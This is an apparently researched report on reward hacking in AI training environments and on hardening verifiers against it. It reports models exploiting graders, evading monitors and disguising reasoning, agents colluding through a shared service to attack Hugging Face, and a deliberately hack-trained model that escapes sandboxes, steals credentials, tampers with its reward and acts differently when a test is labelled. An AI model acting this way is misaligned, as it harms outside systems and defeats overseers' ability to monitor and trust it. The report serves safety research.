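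OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did this work for the Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra did it for KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors. The team then tested the results with three models it considers stronger: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each made three attempts per task in each condition. The *attack success rate* is the share of these deliberate attempts in which a judge confirmed that the model earned the reward by an exploit.

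The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the starting rates in this experiment don't show how common exploits are in general.

### Results against three stronger attackers

Each cell gives three percentages of attempts: for the original environment, after separation, and after all the repairs.

| Tasks | Attacker | Attack success without the verifier's code | Attack success with the verifier's code | Honest attempts that passed |
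| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (102) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |
| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 | 94.2 → 91.2 → 90.3 |
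| SETA (155) | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 |
| SETA (155) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 84.5 |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 | 95.6 → 98.7 → 96.9 |
| KernelBench (53) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 | 98.7 → 100.0 → 98.1 |
| KernelBench (53) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 90.6 |

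Attackers that couldn't read the verifier did far worse after hardening. Claude Opus 5 started with a 69.9% success rate on the Terminal-Bench tasks. Separation alone lowered that to 30.1%, and the repairs lowered it further to 12.1%.

When Opus 5 could read the verifier, separation made little difference, and the model still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after all the repairs. Sol and Gemini succeeded less often, but within three attempts all three attackers found exploits in more than half of the tasks in every collection. The share ranged from 58.8% for Gemini on Terminal-Bench to 90.6% for Sol on KernelBench.

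In another condition, the attackers got descriptions of publicly documented exploits instead of the verifier's code. For Terminal-Bench, most of these exploits tampered with software the verifier relies on. Opus 5's success rate with the descriptions fell from 95.4% to 18.3% after separation, and to 5.2% after the repairs. With all the rounds of repair but no separation, the rate was still 82.0%. A weaker model apparently can't make up for a badly placed verifier by patching it.

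The generated SETA tasks were the hardest to repair. Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of attempts without seeing the verifier, nearly three times its rate on Terminal-Bench. One possible reason is that system administration is the largest category in SETA, at least in its later version. Such work changes the state of a whole machine, and a separate verifier can't easily check that from a short list of files. Even these figures leave out some difficult cases, because the team started from 241 exploitable SETA tasks and kept only the 155 that still worked after automatic separation and that Luna could solve.

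On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 without access to the verifier exploited 18 of the 102 tasks, and on those 18 it succeeded in about 69% of its attempts. Hardening had therefore stopped this attacker on most tasks, at least within three attempts, but the rest were still easy to exploit. An exploit that usually works on one task can dominate what a model learns from that task in training, even when the average exploit rate across all tasks is low.

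Across the three collections, Opus 5 could at first exploit 295 tasks without seeing the verifier. After hardening, all three of its attempts failed on 201 of them. Those 201 tasks may still be exploitable, since an attacker that succeeds one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

### What more rounds achieved

The team also tested the Terminal-Bench environments partway through the process, again with Opus 5.

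| Rounds of repair | Attack success without the verifier's code | Attack success with the verifier's code | Honest attempts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separation only) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit against uninformed attackers came in the first five rounds. Against informed attackers, each further round helped a little. The rate fell by about 0.8 points per round between rounds 10 and 15, and even if that pace continued, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds.

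Extra rounds of hardening help only while the weaker attacker keeps finding exploits, and the process stops when it finds none. This is a bigger obstacle than money. Hardening a Terminal-Bench task cost about $1.45 in model charges, not counting some of the judging. Even a hundred times that would be less than the $200 or more that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly paid for a single task.

In one KernelBench task, for example, the model has to write a faster program for averaging a large array of numbers. Terra's first three exploits interfered with the reference program or its stored outputs. The fourth returned correct answers while the verifier was checking them and empty ones while it was measuring speed. After a repair, Terra found it could compute one correct answer and reuse it, because the timed runs all had the same input. Each of the five repairs passed every check on honest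 solutions. Terra's next three attacks failed, so the process ended and labelled the environment "robust". Opus 5 then found another exploit, which shifted the work to hardware that the timer didn't measure.

Attacking each repaired version worked better than collecting attacks in advance. On Terminal-Bench, Luna gathered up to 15 successful attacks against the separated environment and then made a single repair, subject to the same checks. Opus 5 succeeded against the repaired environment in 24.5% of attempts when it couldn't see the verifier's code and 83.3% when it could. With the full process, which attacked each repaired version, those rates were 12.1% and 63.1%. The full process cost about six times as much per task, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

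In a separate project, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that repeated patching can remove many exploits. They built a system that wrote exploits for ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Patching cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on four benchmarks. Those four had no fatal design flaws, so the result is weak evidence about environments that need rebuilding.

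### Repairs that reject honest work

A repairer can always stop exploits by making the verifier stricter, up to the point where it rejects everything. The three checks on each repair are meant to prevent this, and Zeng and colleagues measured what happened without them. Opus 5's attack success rate was lower than with the full process, at 7.5% without access to the verifier's code and 57.5% with access. But only 71.2% of its honest attempts passed, compared with 91.2% when the checks were used. Most of the loss had happened by the second round. On about a quarter of the tasks, none of its three honest attempts passed.

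For training, that is a poor trade, because the verifier is closer to sound but much less complete.

Replaying known solutions protected honest work more than the other two checks. Without it, 87.6% of honest attempts passed. Removing the fresh attempt left the average almost unchanged, at 91.5%, but that check caught mistakes that replay missed. In a task that asks for a command-line image classifier, Luna shortened the list of files passed to the verifier, and all 11 known solutions still worked. A fresh solution failed because part of its code was in a file no longer on the list. Luna put the file back on the list, and the repair then passed.

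The June version of the study had a more serious failure. Zhong and colleagues used Google's small Gemini 3 Flash to harden KernelBench, and checked each repair only against the reference solution. That solution didn't submit its program in the standard way shown in the task's instructions. The repairs blocked the standard method along with the exploits, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Flash had earlier tested a solution submitted the standard way, on its own initiative, and fixed the problem, but later repairs imported from other tasks overwrote the fix. When the team showed Flash some of the rejected solutions, it relaxed the verifier, and 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's passed. No attack succeeded before or after this change.

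The builder can therefore repair soundness and completeness together, but it needs a varied set of honest solutions. For a task that no available model can solve yet, the reference solution may be the only one to check against. Those are the tasks a developer most wants for training a stronger successor. Luna could solve every task in the October experiment, so the experiment didn't test this case.

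### More information against more ability

The weaker models did well mainly because they could read the verifier's code. When Luna attacked without it, the finished environments were not much better than those that had only been separated. Opus 5 succeeded in 25.8% of attempts when it could not read the code, compared with 30.1% after separation alone, and in 91.2% when it could. Stopping Luna from changing the list of files had a similar effect, with Opus 5 succeeding in 24.2% of attempts without the code and 86.6% with it.

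This supports a version of the optimistic argument. A builder can read its own verifier's code and a successor normally can't, which can partly make up for the builder's lower ability. Zhong and colleagues report one exploit that attackers with the code found twice and a stronger attacker without the code missed in all 49 attempts. A builder that finds such an exploit can remove it before a successor can use it.

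But once the stronger model had the same information, it could usually still exploit the verifier. This is the situation the argument from search describes. Luna had read the same verifier and repeatedly attacked and repaired it, yet Opus 5 could still exploit 71.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Luna may have known about some of the remaining exploits but been unable to repair them within 15 rounds. It hadn't found others, such as the one in the array-averaging task.

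Which result matters more depends on how much a successor learns about its verifier. During training, a model usually sees only the task and its workspace, so the lower figures are more relevant. But it also makes far more than three attempts and gradually learns from the rewards what passes. Forty-nine failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and training can make even a rare success common. A successor might also already know the verifier, since SETA and Terminal-Bench are public and later models could be trained on their tests. The informed attacker is therefore a pessimistic but not absurd stand-in for a successor.

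### Attackers on request and models in training

All these attackers cheated because the researchers asked them to. Models also use exploits without being asked, but less often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text games and gave models ordinary instructions to play. On average across 12 models and four kinds of exploit, the models used an exploit in 17.2% of three-game runs. In a separate experiment, they generally did so more often on harder games, and explicitly prohibiting exploits reduced their use but didn't eliminate it.

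Even a low starting rate of cheating could matter, mainly on tasks that a model almost never solves honestly. Suppose a successor tries to cheat in 1% of its rollouts and succeeds as often as Opus 5 did on the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks without access to the verifier's code. About one rollout in 800 would then earn a false reward.

Zeng and colleagues didn't train any model in the repaired environments. Their results therefore show how well the verifiers withstand a few deliberate attacks, but not what a model would learn from thousands of rewarded rollouts.

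Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) ran the closest experiment with training, in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of honest and cheating examples, then trained it with RL on 256 software projects with known weaknesses. Without any protection, cheating stayed rare for the first 50 steps, then spread to about two-thirds of rollouts in the last ten steps. Checking the environments only at the start would have been misleading.

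In the protected run, automatic detectors checked for signs of cheating, such as changed test files or access to data outside the code. When a passing rollout triggered a detector, Qwen3-32B repaired the environment while training continued. The rollout kept its reward, so the model being trained had no immediate incentive to hide what it had done. Over the run, the share of rollouts that cheated fell from 36.9% to 0.06%. The model solved 46.7% of 120 held-out tasks without cheating at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% for the unprotected run.

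The detectors account for much of the drop in cheating. Using them to withhold rewards, without repairing anything, reduced cheating to 0.14%, though the model then solved only 38.3% of the held-out tasks. Repairing environments during training also worked better than repairing them only beforehand. But the repairer had eight times as many parameters as the model in training, so these results don't show whether a weaker repairer could keep up with a stronger model.

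In a less encouraging comparison run, Qwen3-32B read each rollout's reasoning and code and penalised suspected cheating. After step 67 it caught fewer than 1% of the exploits, despite being the more capable model, because the smaller model had learned to give innocent-looking explanations for its shortcuts. When the same judge read only the code, it held cheating to 0.25%.

Some developers combine several of these protections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which each software patch was tested in a separate environment. When a patch passed, another model examined the submitted code and the verifier. Patches that this model classified as successful hacks received no reward.

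### Rewards based on signed records

Sometimes no repair to the tests can help, because the final state doesn't contain the necessary evidence. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as that of an ordinary deletion. A verifier could tell them apart only by checking the model's actions.

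*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) bases the reward on records of the model's actions that the model cannot write or change. The model can act only through a program that records its commands. Network requests go to a gateway that records them and forwards nothing, and a sensor reports whenever anything opens an off-limits file. A separate program, out of the model's reach, signs each entry so any later change would show. After the attempt, a verifier with no network access reads the signed record and the final state of the task's files and services. It ignores the model's own account, except when checking particular lines of a final report against the record. The reward is 1 only if the attempt meets every requirement.

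One task asks the model to replace a leaked access key without opening files that contain other services' secrets. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 attempted it eight times each, with no instruction to cheat. The model opened a forbidden file in 11 of the 24 attempts, including seven of Haiku's and one of Opus's. This usually happened when it searched the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, often as a final check. A verifier that checked only the final state would have missed these violations. When Ghosh added a paragraph that repeated the rule and explained that it applied to searches too, none of the models opened a forbidden file in another 24 attempts.

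This arrangement protects the evidence, but somebody still has to write the rules for judging it. Ghosh tests those rules before release with scripted attempts. Across the published tasks, four honest solutions must earn a reward of 1 and 40 scripted cheats must earn 0. The early verifiers still had several holes. Testing and a hostile review showed, for instance, that a model could fake a test run and that submitted code could search for the hidden test cases. One scripted cheat hid the new key in a file by writing it backwards and got the full reward. Ghosh closed each hole and added it to the tests, but the tests cover only cheats that somebody has thought of.

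In 127 attempts on eight tasks, Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the verifier would have rewarded. Only one of those tasks is public, and a model that isn't trying to cheat is a weak test of a verifier.

Ghosh also lists what the verifiers don't check. They read only certain lines of the model's final report, so false claims elsewhere in it could go unnoticed. They can't detect a secret that the model has encrypted, and they don't scan temporary folders or the model's home directory for copies of the secret. In one of the published tasks, an otherwise correct program can earn the full reward while treating one test case as an exception. Ghosh trained no model against these verifiers, and warns that a model trained this way may find holes that ordinary attempts don't reveal.

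## Anthropic's training environments in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found holes of this kind during full-scale training. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company fell behind in checking its environments that spring and stopped changing them for about a month to catch up. Anthropic published the post after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company suspected that flawed training environments were partly to blame. The post is a company's account of its own mistakes, so its explanations warrant more caution than its dates and counts.

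### Three days of training undone

In February 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, which turned out to be far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments did have a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also exploiting another reward, which Anthropic had added to encourage honesty, by piling on disclaimers and caveats to raise its score.

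Neither behaviour took much ingenuity. An honest answer to a doubtful question usually contains a caveat, so a verifier that rewards caveats will often reward honesty. Once every answer has caveats, readers can no longer use them to identify the doubtful claims. The notes to the reviewer are harder to prevent, because the model carried a habit from some environments into others where it served no purpose. Those other environments may have been sound, in which case a filter that examines one environment at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

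Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing. Changing the environments alone would have removed the reward for the habits, but the model might have kept them for some time. A rollback discards little training only if somebody notices the problem early. In this case the evidence was visible in the model's text, which won't be true of every exploit.

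### What the automatic checks missed

Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the problem only late in training. The tools began as a few classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment, before and during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Mythos Preview, explains that the review before training looked for exploits and for prompts that didn't match the reward. This review found many faults, which Anthropic fixed. But the company had not measured how well the review worked, and knew that Mythos Preview had still trained in some faulty environments.

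During training, other monitors check the model's attempts. Anthropic tested a key part of this system on realistic examples of reward hacking, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The examples it missed included some in which the model did only the graded part of a task, and one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. These look like ordinary work, and a monitor can't recognise them without information about the task's purpose, which the builder of a faulty verifier has often failed to write down.

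The monitor worked well when Mythos Preview had one chance to disguise a hack. When the model could use feedback to revise its disguise many times, about 40% of the hacks scored below the alarm threshold. A model in training would get such feedback only if the monitor's output affected the model's reward, which Anthropic avoids. Lu and colleagues' experiment shows why, since a judge that penalised suspicious reasoning soon caught almost nothing.

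A separate review looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power or influence, and found none of concern. By August a Mythos model was carrying out this review, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published that month. This is a practical use of the generation–verification gap, with a current model checking the environments that will train later ones. Mowshowitz points out that the check has a weakness because it assumes the model will do each task in the intended way. If a task lacks a necessary part, or has a shortcut the reviewer misses, training may reward something quite different from what the reviewer assessed.

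The most widespread fault that Anthropic reported in April was a technical error that let the reward code see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. Developers try to prevent this because a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people can then no longer rely on that reasoning to find out what the model is doing. The error affected office tasks, tasks in which the model operates a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that all its environments shared, so a reviewer who read only the individual verifiers could have missed them.

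### More environments than people could review

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than ever, and its vetting could not keep up. The automated review could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide whether the flag was right. Anthropic writes that exploits and misconfigurations began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If a company produces $a$ environments a week, its monitors flag a share $f$ of them, and its staff can settle $c$ flags a week, the backlog grows each week by

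$$f a - c$$

whenever this is positive. Suppose the company produces 1,000 environments a week, the monitors flag 10%, and staff can settle 60 flags. The backlog grows by 40 a week. If production doubles and nothing else changes, it grows by 140. A builder can therefore write environments exactly as good as before and still overwhelm the people who check them, simply by writing more. Automatic repair, like that of Zeng and colleagues, could relieve the bottleneck, though somebody or something still has to check the repairs.

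In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software so that every environment and reward must follow an agreed specification, and they added safeguards against exposing the model's reasoning. Each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and each repaired environment had to pass the new review before it could enter another training run.

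During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. That is a lot for environments already in use, which an automated review was supposed to have covered. However, the figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as exploits, and Anthropic doesn't give separate numbers for each. It also can't be compared directly with the 22% of command-line tasks in which Zeng and colleagues found exploits, because their attackers made about 21 deliberate attempts at each task. Such a search may find weaknesses that a review would miss.

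Some faulty environments stayed in training even though monitors had flagged them, because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic says only that this happened "in some cases", but such mistakes could double the number of faulty environments left in training. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 faulty environments, along with 80 sound ones. Half of its warnings are false, so a busy reviewer may come to distrust them all. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a quarter of the correct warnings, 20 faulty environments stay in training in addition to the 20 the monitor missed.

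In this case, the automated monitors recognised the fault and people overruled them, whereas discussions of weaker builders usually assume that a model will miss a fault that a person would see. In response, Anthropic has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. Greater precision would save reviewers time and give them more reason to believe the remaining warnings.

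### How many environments Claude wrote

The August post doesn't include a count of the environments Claude wrote, and neither does the April report's account of how Anthropic checks them. The closest figures are about code in general. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. According to the August risk report, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, according to the April report.

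Training environments consist largely of code, so Claude probably wrote much of the code in Anthropic's. But writing a test script to a specification is different from inventing the task and deciding what counts as success. The August post mentions "environment owners" who tested and fixed the environments "they'd built", which suggests that people were still in charge of individual environments, perhaps with much help from Claude.

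Outside evaluators haven't settled the matter either. The evaluation organisation METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data that autumn. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic's history therefore can't show whether environments written by Claude are worse than those written by people, but it does show that Anthropic had more environments than it could review. AI assistance makes this more likely to happen again, because the backlog will return if models speed up the writing of environments while people still settle every flag. Benzinga reports that Anthropic considers its internal research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated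 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

### Tasks that could not be solved

Anthropic has found that environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they are vulnerable to cheating or impossible to solve without it. If a task is impossible to solve without cheating, every reward the model earns is for cheating, but a filter based on pass rates can still keep the task because it looks like a hard problem that the model has just begun to solve. For example, if a model's exploits succeed in 1% of attempts, an impossible task has a 63% chance of passing a filter like DeepSeek's, which requires at least one rewarded attempt in 100.

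An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far capable agents may go when they face impossible tasks. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. This was an evaluation, but it had the same parts as a training environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the vulnerabilities could not be used to break in. The benchmark's developers had included these by mistake, because it is sometimes hard to tell whether a vulnerability is usable.

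The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Some agents noticed signs of others there and turned the service into a message board. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

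The shared service was a fault in the environment, not in the verifier. Reading the scoring program, or attacking it with a single agent, would not have revealed that thousands of agents running at the same time could cooperate. Most of the verifier tests described so far cover one attempt at a time, so they would probably miss this kind of fault.

The verifier was also weaker than the agents believed. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything, and as far as METR could tell, the verifier would have accepted them. But the agents thought it would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the verifier worked. Believing in a strict verifier didn't push these agents towards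 honest work, because the task was impossible to solve honestly.

Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. Its stated reason is that agents often look outside a task's intended limits when they can't complete it.

### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

Both companies paused some of their training after the summer's incidents, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both also pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem. To test this idea, Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with large-scale RL in 80 of its own production environments that it knew were hackable. Monitors had caught models reward hacking in some of these environments during a real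 training run, and Anthropic had found the weakness in others during quality review.

The resulting model, which Anthropic calls Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit these environments. Anthropic also tested it in simulations based partly on the real incidents, in which another language model simulated the computers it acted on. Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked the systems of both its developer and outside companies to get an answer key. In one simulation, it was told that it had access to the real internet and that all outside targets were out of scope. It attacked an outside company's systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.

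The starting checkpoint, from before this training, never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. This comparison alone can't show that the exploits were responsible, because extensive RL in sound environments might also make a model more persistent. However, several of Anthropic's publicly available models had also been through extensive RL, in environments that Anthropic had tried to keep free of exploits, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree, which makes that explanation less likely.

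Hacker-Opus seems to have learned a fairly specific behavior. It sought a high score on its current task and would do serious harm to get one. It appeared well aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a higher reward. Anthropic found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. The lack of sabotage would matter if a model like this wrote environments for its successor.

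This pattern also makes the problem hard to detect. In early results that Mowshowitz quotes from the August risk report, Hacker-Opus cheated often on a coding test called ImpossibleCode. When the same test was presented as an evaluation of reward hacking, it cheated much less and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The starting model's cheating rate hardly changed. Hacker-Opus was apparently still trying to satisfy the grader, so the labelled test measured how well it could guess which behaviour would score well. A developer that relied on openly labelled tests could therefore conclude that its environments had done little damage.

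Anthropic regards Hacker-Opus as a plausible example of what its ordinary training might have produced if it had not worked to find and repair faults. The comparison may overstate the danger from its actual environments. All 80 environments in the experiment were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged somewhat more than a tenth of its production mix, and only some of those for reward hacking. A model that meets exploits in one environment out of 20 also gets plenty of reward for honest work. However, the experiment used only weaknesses that Anthropic had already found, and a production run may also contain unnoticed ones.

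### A milder result in two open models

Another team trained two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of hackable coding environments. Both models discovered exploits during RL without being told that any existed. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. The team had designed one set of environments so that each problem would need a different exploit, but GPT-OSS learned to tamper with the software that ran the tests, which worked on every problem. The designers had underestimated the model, as the argument from search predicts.

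The habit carried over to new environments that were built quite differently. On several tests that the team had kept out of training, both models attempted exploits much more often than before training, and succeeded more often. But they didn't become generally malicious. On six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, their scores stayed at about zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test of interfering with monitoring, both before and after training. Tests of the models' character also showed almost nothing undesirable.

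To try to provoke a worse result, the team added instructions partway through training that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. The theory was that a model that learns to defy such instructions might come to see itself as bad. Cheating dropped for a while and then rose again, and the models ignored the instructions in their reasoning. The tests of broader misalignment showed practically no change. In Ghosh's experiment, a clear rule was enough to stop Claude models from opening forbidden files, but nobody was rewarding those models for breaking it.

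The two experiments' findings are more alike than their headline results suggest. In both, models trained on exploits sought reward when they could see or guess how it was awarded, and otherwise behaved much as they had before. The main difference is how far the models would go to get reward. Hacker-Opus carried out long attacks on other people's systems, while the open models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In a maze task, for example, the open models seldom looked around the sandbox, where they could have found and exploited the reward function.

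Part of the difference may come from the tests. Hacker-Opus behaved worst in long cybersecurity simulations with an answer key to steal, whereas many of the tests for the open models had no obvious reward to pursue. If Anthropic had run only tests without an obvious reward, it might have reported a mild result too. Capability probably matters as well, because a model needs both skill and persistence to get through a long series of obstacles. The team that tested the open models suspects that some of the limited spread reflects what its models were able to do.

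The training also differed in that Anthropic used real production environments, while the open models trained almost entirely on software tasks that were probably less realistic. The team thinks its RL may have been too short or too weak, especially for Kimi, which was harder to train. A small penalty for long answers may also have discouraged the models from exploring. Another possible explanation is that a model learns to think of itself as a cheater from a few exploits that always work, but learns only a set of tricks from many different ones. This doesn't fit Hacker-Opus very well, since its 80 production environments presumably contained many different exploits.

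The explanation that these two models can't become broadly misaligned looks weak, because both did when the team trained them to imitate examples of bad behaviour instead of using RL. Neither experiment changed one factor at a time, so how much each of the other factors contributed remains a guess. If capability accounts for much of the difference, the mild result gives little reassurance about more capable successors.

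### How much the environments explain

Anthropic later examined four incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems, all during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As at OpenAI, the crucial fault was in the setup around the task rather than in the verifier. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had sealed off the environments as intended.

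The models still behaved badly once they were online. Anthropic identified two problems, recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (explaining away evidence that a system is real). It searched its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning occurred during RL but didn't become more common as training went on, so the environments probably weren't rewarding it directly.

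This finding counts against blaming faulty environments for everything, and Anthropic doesn't do so. But it concerns biased reasoning, whereas Hacker-Opus's behaviour looks more like recklessness. A stable rate during RL also doesn't rule out an indirect effect, since the notes to the reviewer had shown that a model can carry a habit into situations where nothing rewards it.

Better environments may also have helped. Biased reasoning has generally declined from one production model to the next, and in an experiment, adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it further. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated,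 so the 30% rate may not predict what they would do on a real network. Despite these improvements, Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

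## Defects carried across several generations of models

Reward hacking could also become harder to reduce because each model helps to build the environments for the next. A model trained in faulty environments may learn that passing the tests is as good as doing the task. When it then helps to write and check new environments, it may let through the kinds of fault it has learned to overlook. The next model would learn the same lesson more often and pass on more faults. The AI researcher Will Brown described this mechanism in September 2026. It requires only that a model's standards have dropped, not that the model deliberately corrupt its successor.

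Direct evidence is scarce, and the available experiments each cover one part of the mechanism. R-Zero's labels became less accurate with every iteration, but mainly because its questions became harder. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found few systems that rewrite their own evaluator without human review, though they add that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish.

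### Code, habits and a widening gap

A defect can reach the next generation of models through inherited code, because developers train several models in the same environments and often reuse parts of old environments in new ones. The error that exposed Claude's private reasoning affected three models because it was in software that all of Anthropic's environments shared. Another example is answers left in the sandbox, which the *Maco-RL* team found models using in two sets of training tasks and in two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on a system for training agents, reports the same kind of defect in its coding tasks. If the training tasks and the benchmark have the same leak, a model that learns to use it will score higher on both, and the developer may mistake this for progress.

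Inherited code can spread a defect even if every model is honest. People designed the SWE-bench format, and its leak spread because other teams adopted the format. This is probably the easiest kind of inherited defect to fix, since one repair to the shared code can fix every environment that uses it.

The builder's habits are harder to trace. A successor may start from the same weights as the builder, or imitate the builder's rollouts before its own RL begins. Anthropic's summary of *Subliminal Learning* (2025) describes a model that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although they never mentioned owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way, but only if both models share a base model, as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 do. The result may not apply to a successor that learns by RL from its own attempts, because it is exposed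 to the builder's writing only through the task and the reward, while the second model in the experiment imitated the first one's text.

Even a weak habit could matter if training strengthens it. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which RL amplified hacking that began with a small amount of contaminated data. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 training runs on coding tasks, with more than 19 million rollouts. A model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking would begin, because the training recipe and chance also mattered. More rollouts per prompt made hacking begin earlier, and ordering tasks from easy to hard made hacking worse. When the team used a simulator to choose tasks and their order, hacking began 96.6% later. Developers can therefore influence whether an inherited habit grows stronger.

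Failing to report faults is the habit that matters most for the next generation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models commonly cheat when he gives them very difficult tasks in long-running projects. He says they don't make the cheating clear and typically don't flag it in later work on the same project. This is based on his experience of using the models, not a controlled experiment. But a model that behaved this way while building a training environment might see a test accept bad work and leave the test unchanged.

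Even if a builder writes new code and works carefully, it will miss more exploits if its successors improve faster than its ability to write and test verifiers. The developer would then need smaller capability gains between models, or tools that help the builder find exploits it would miss alone. Repairing old code wouldn't help.

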